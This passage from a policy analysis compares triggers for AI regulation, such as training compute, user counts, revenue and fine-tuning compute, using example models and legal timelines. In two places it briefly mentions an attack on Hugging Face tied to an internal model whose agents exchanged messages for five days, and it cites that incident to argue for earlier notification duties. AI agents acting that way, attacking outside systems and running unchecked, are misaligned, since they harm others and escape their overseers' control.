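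2. Popular chatbot: it took 5 × 10^24 FLOP and has 50 million EU users. If 2% of them pay $20 a month, its developer earns $240 million a year.
3. Open-weight model near the frontier: DeepSeek's V4-Pro, assuming that the company's revenue is below $500 million.
4. Laptop model: a small company distilled it from a larger model. It has 8 billion parameters and took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.
5. Heavily fine-tuned model: Composer 2.5, which the company Cursor built by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.
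6. Internal model: a company with billions in revenue spent 2 × 10^26 FLOP on it and runs tens of thousands of agents on it, but has not released it. OpenAI ran an internal-only model this way before the Hugging Face attack.
7. Biology model: it took 2 × 10^23 FLOP of training on DNA and protein sequences, has a few hundred users and can help redesign a virus.

### Estimating the two uncertain cases

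V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion for each token, according to The Decoder. Kili Technology, which sells data-labelling tools, reports that DeepSeek trained the model on 32 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives 6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^13) = 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 6% below the EU threshold. Mistakenly using all the parameters would give 3.1 × 10^26, above every threshold in force.

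The lower figure covers only pre-training. DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models and merged their abilities through distillation, and the EU counts such work towards the total. If this work added 7% to the compute, V4-Pro would exceed 10^25. DeepSeek used about 20% for R1-Zero, so V4-Pro probably exceeds the threshold, but outsiders can't confirm this.

V4-Pro is one of several open-weight models that are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that newer open models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

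Composer 2.5 is easier to classify. Cursor made the previous version by continuing Kimi K2.5's pre-training, mostly on code, and then using large-scale reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). For version 2.5, 85% of the total compute went into Cursor's own training, according to its *Composer* page. That is 5.7 times the compute used to train the base model, and 17 times the EU's one-third threshold for modifications.

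The total is less certain. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which gives 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If that is all of Moonshot's 15% share, the total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* divides Moonshot's share equally between Kimi K2 and K2.5, so if the token count covers only K2, the total is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Either way, Cursor's own compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP and the total is below 10^26 FLOP.

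### The result

The table applies one threshold for each trigger, even where no current law uses that trigger alone:

- training compute: 10^25 FLOP
- users: 45 million a month in the EU
- revenue: $500 million a year
- fine-tuning: more than a third of the original model's compute
- inference: a trillion tokens a day, or 10,000 agents at once on an unreleased model
- capability: a score close to the best models on general benchmarks

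"Before" means the trigger fires before release or, for the internal model, before staff start using it. "After" means people are already using the model.

| Model | Training compute | Users | Revenue | Fine-tuning | Inference | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used frontier model | Before | After | Before | No | After | Before |
| Popular chatbot | No | After | No | No | No | Depends on the cut-off |
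| V4-Pro | Probably, before | Unlikely | No | No | Unlikely | Probably, before |
| Laptop model | No | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Composer 2.5 | Before | No | Depends on affiliates | Before | Possibly, after | Before |
| Internal model | Before | No | Before | No | Before | Before |
| Biology model | No | No | No | No | No | Only with a biology test |

Training compute catches more models than any other trigger except perhaps capability tests, which catch roughly the same ones. A user-count threshold is the only trigger certain to catch the popular chatbot. Inference volume misses it because 50 million people who each get two 1,000-token answers use only 100 billion tokens a day.

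Almost no trigger catches the laptop model, but regulators may get some warning. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be longer, because developers often tune small open models to do well on benchmarks. If a frontier model shows a dangerous ability, a regulator has perhaps a year before people can run something similar at home. The duties that matter are those on the larger model's developer, who can limit access to its outputs before others copy them.

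### Whether the duties fit the risk

A trigger that finds the right model is of little use if the duties that follow do not reduce the danger.

Widely used frontier models are covered best. The AI Act and California's SB 53 require their developers to assess catastrophic risks, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) adds harms to elections, minors and mental health if the model is used in a search engine or platform that the Commission has designated. The state laws cover such a model only if its training compute is high enough. A model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, would fall outside SB 53 even with the same audience.

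For the popular chatbot, the most likely harms are bias and misinformation. If the chatbot searches the web, the DSA applies, and its duties fit these harms well. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ChatGPT's risk assessment should also cover how it selects and cites news sources, since the DSA lists media pluralism as a separate risk. Researchers linked to non-profit organisations also gain a right to data publicly accessible on the chatbot's interface.

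If the chatbot does not search, its developer has no such duties unless the Commission designates the model under the AI Act. Even then, the duties would do little about political bias, because the developer would have to red-team the model (attack it to find its weaknesses) for help with weapons, but tests for bias would be optional.

V4-Pro has the opposite problem. The AI Act's evaluation duty fits the model's risks well because the test happens before release, while DeepSeek can still decide not to publish the parameters. The duties that apply after release are much weaker. Protecting the parameters from theft is pointless once anyone can download them, and DeepSeek can't report incidents that happen on computers it doesn't control.

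Evaluation and incident reporting fit the main danger from Composer 2.5, which is that a coding agent damages a computer system or helps someone attack one. Cursor offers the model only in its own products, so it can monitor use and withdraw the model. Cursor might object that a coding model is not general-purpose, but that argument looks weak because it describes Composer 2 answering questions and writing plans as well as editing code. SB 53 does not apply to Composer 2.5 because the model's training compute is below the law's threshold. Cursor is training a larger model from scratch with ten times as much compute, and the total of between 2 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed that threshold.

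SB 53 covers the internal model before anyone outside the company can use it, and the required safety framework must address internal use. The quarterly risk summaries are less suited to this case because one could arrive months after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents exchanged messages for five days. Requiring developers to notify a regulator before launching thousands of agents would work better, but none of these laws does so.

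None of these triggers catches the biology model. Lowering the general compute threshold to reach it would work poorly. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so many more laboratories could exceed a threshold low enough to catch them. Data quality also matters more for these tools, and researchers have not established whether scaling laws hold for them. Testing for the specific ability and limiting who can obtain the model would address the danger more directly. Regulators would still have to find the model first, perhaps by asking developers what data they used.

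### Early and late triggers

The same model can pass different thresholds almost two years apart. Suppose a startup plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It releases the model in a web-searching chatbot that gains 60 million EU users in its first month and keeps them. The startup earns $150 million in 2027 and $700 million in 2028.

| Date | What happens | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | The startup estimates its training compute | It must notify the European Commission within two weeks |
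| March 2027 | Training begins | It becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 |
| July 2027 | Pre-training ends | Capability tests become possible, but no score triggers a duty |
| September 2027 | Release | Annex XIII's business-user presumption could soon apply |
| End of January 2028 | The six-month user average reaches 50 million | It passes the DSA threshold |
| June 2028 | Four months after the earliest possible designation | The DSA's extra duties could begin |
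| January 2029 | Revenue for 2028 is above $500 million | The full SB 53 duties begin |

The June date holds only if the Commission acts at once. The Commission took about ten months to designate ChatGPT after OpenAI first reported a figure above the threshold. At that pace, the DSA duties would begin in April 2029, 19 months after release.

How much the delay matters depends on the harm. Someone could steal the model in July 2027, and it could misbehave in the startup's own tests, so only the compute triggers come early enough for those risks. Political bias can't affect a large audience until September. The delay then leaves that audience exposed for at least nine months. This is a serious defect in the DSA's timetable, but it isn't an argument against counting users, because a law could require the startup to forecast its user numbers before release and start the duties on the launch date.

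### Joining conditions with "and" or "or"

SB 53 reserves its full duties for developers that pass both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold, so the revenue threshold can only reduce the number of models covered. The EU puts a model in its systemic-risk category if the compute presumption applies or the Commission designates it, so designation can only add to the models covered by the presumption.

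Suppose developers release 100 models, and 20 of them pose risks that the duties would reduce. A compute threshold and a user threshold each select 15 models, 10 of them risky. Seven models pass both thresholds, and six of those are risky.

| Rule | Models covered | Risky models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Users alone | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Compute and users | 7 | 14 | 1 |
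| Compute or users | 23 | 6 | 9 |

Compared with compute alone, an "or" rule catches four more risky models and four more harmless ones, while an "and" rule catches four fewer of each. The better choice depends on what the duties cost. If developers only have to send a short notification, covering nine harmless models under "or" hardly matters. If each model needs a $10 million annual audit, auditing the harmless ones costs $90 million a year under "or" and $10 million under "and".

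This supports Heim and Koessler's proposal to attach cheap, provisional duties to crude measures and save expensive duties for measures that track risk more closely. A legislature could require basic reporting from developers that meet either trigger, and make them pay for audits only if they meet both. SB 53 already does part of this, because passing the compute threshold is enough to bring its basic duties.

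In practice, the EU's "or" has worked much like the row for compute alone. A model enters through the second route only when the Commission designates it, and no such designation was publicly known by early December 2026. If the compute threshold stays fixed, it will cover more models every year. In 2025, Epoch AI projected more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, though that may be too high because training runs have grown more slowly since then.

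Other rules combine conditions too. Kimi K2.5's licence requires a product to credit the model once it has 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, according to Digital Applied, so it covers both a popular free app and a specialist tool with high revenue. In contrast, the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms, requires a company to meet both numerical and qualitative tests. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT could eventually fall under that law as well.

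### How the triggers do on the five tests

Heim and Koessler rated possible triggers in 2024 on criteria that include the five tests. The first three rows below give their ratings. They did not rate the other three triggers, so those rows are rougher judgements based on how the laws work.

| Trigger | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Known before release | Hard to evade | Outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
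| Training compute | Medium | High | Yes, even before training | High | High |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | Sometimes | High | Medium |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Yes, but not before training | Low to medium | Medium |
| Revenue | Low | High | For established companies | High | High |
| Fine-tuning compute | Low to medium | Medium | Yes | Low to medium | Low |
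| Inference volume | Low to medium | Medium | For planned internal use | Medium | Low to medium |

Some of the 2024 ratings now look too favorable, because distillation can cut training compute substantially and people who use a model through other companies are hard to count.

Composer illustrates why verifying fine-tuning is rated low. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company. A regulator can't compare a modification to the original model without knowing which model that was.

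Training compute has the best overall record, but adding up the ratings would be misleading because a trigger that tracks risk poorly catches the wrong models, however easy it is to measure. This is why revenue looks better in the table than it is. User counts and training compute have different weaknesses, since user counts come late and compute is a poor indicator of influence.

### The case for keeping training compute as the main trigger

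The best argument for using training compute as a trigger is that some harms can't be undone. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, a law that takes effect afterwards is too late. Only a trigger available before training lets a developer secure the parameters during the run and prepare tests for the finished model. Training compute is the only trigger in the table that is available this early and also tracks the particular model's ability.

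Large training runs may also produce abilities that nobody thought to test for. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. But the article argues that all-or-nothing results are often what matters, since people care whether a self-driving car crashes, not how close it came to avoiding the crash. If a dangerous ability could appear this way, it makes sense to monitor the largest runs without waiting for a test score.

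A law that counts all the compute used in training catches Composer 2.5. The model's starting point took well under 10^25 FLOP, but Cursor used several times that amount on further training. Counting only pre-training compute, as Heim and Koessler prefer, might have missed it. They expected that post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations, but Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, against 69.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. This result supports counting compute more completely, which does not require a different trigger.

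Defenders of compute thresholds can also accept that they miss harms from wide use and leave those to other laws. Heim and Koessler argue that most AI rules, including those on discrimination, privacy and copyright, should not depend on training compute at all. This is a good answer where another law applies, as the DSA does to ChatGPT. It is much weaker for a popular chatbot that never searches the web, or in California, where neither SB 53 nor the AI Transparency Act requires a company to assess how its chatbot affects elections.

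### The case for giving deployment triggers equal weight

The argument for equal weight starts from how likely the harms are. Röttger and colleagues think harms from wide use are almost certainly happening already, while experts disagree about the probability of catastrophes. A law that relies mainly on compute therefore mainly addresses the less certain harms. Severe enough catastrophes could justify that focus, but they would not justify leaving the common harms without a trigger.

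Wide use also increases the danger from misuse. If one user in 10 million would try to do something catastrophic with a model, the chance of having at least one such user is about 10% with 1 million users and over 99% with 50 million. A popular model with a dangerous ability is therefore much riskier than an obscure one with the same ability, and a regulator can't tell them apart by training compute. This calculation assumes that malicious people choose models as everyone else does, but a determined attacker might seek out the obscure model.

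Better algorithms also weaken compute thresholds but not user thresholds. V4-Pro's pre-training is already just below 10^25 FLOP, and future models with similar abilities will probably need less. A chatbot with 50 million users has the same reach however little compute it took to train. Heim and Koessler expect user thresholds to need frequent updates, but better training methods would not be the reason.

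The EU's data protection law is another precedent for counting people. It requires an impact assessment for handling personal data "on a large scale", and most member states defined this by the number of people affected. They chose different numbers, so a law on AI should set one figure for the whole EU.

Giving the two triggers equal weight is most convincing if each brings its own duties. High training compute would require tests for dangerous abilities and protection of the model's parameters. A large audience would require tests for bias, outside audits and access for researchers. The popular chatbot's developer would then not have to guard its model as if it could design a weapon, and the frontier developer could not use a clean weapons test to dismiss concerns about political bias. The drawback is that regulators would need experts in both fields.

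Even then, counting users would miss models whose importance comes from where people use them. Röttger and colleagues leave models in healthcare, infrastructure and finance out of their definition of reach. A model that advises staff at 20 hospitals might have only 5,000 users, but a repeated error could harm patients who never used it. Giving deployment equal weight would therefore also require a trigger based on setting, such as the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses.
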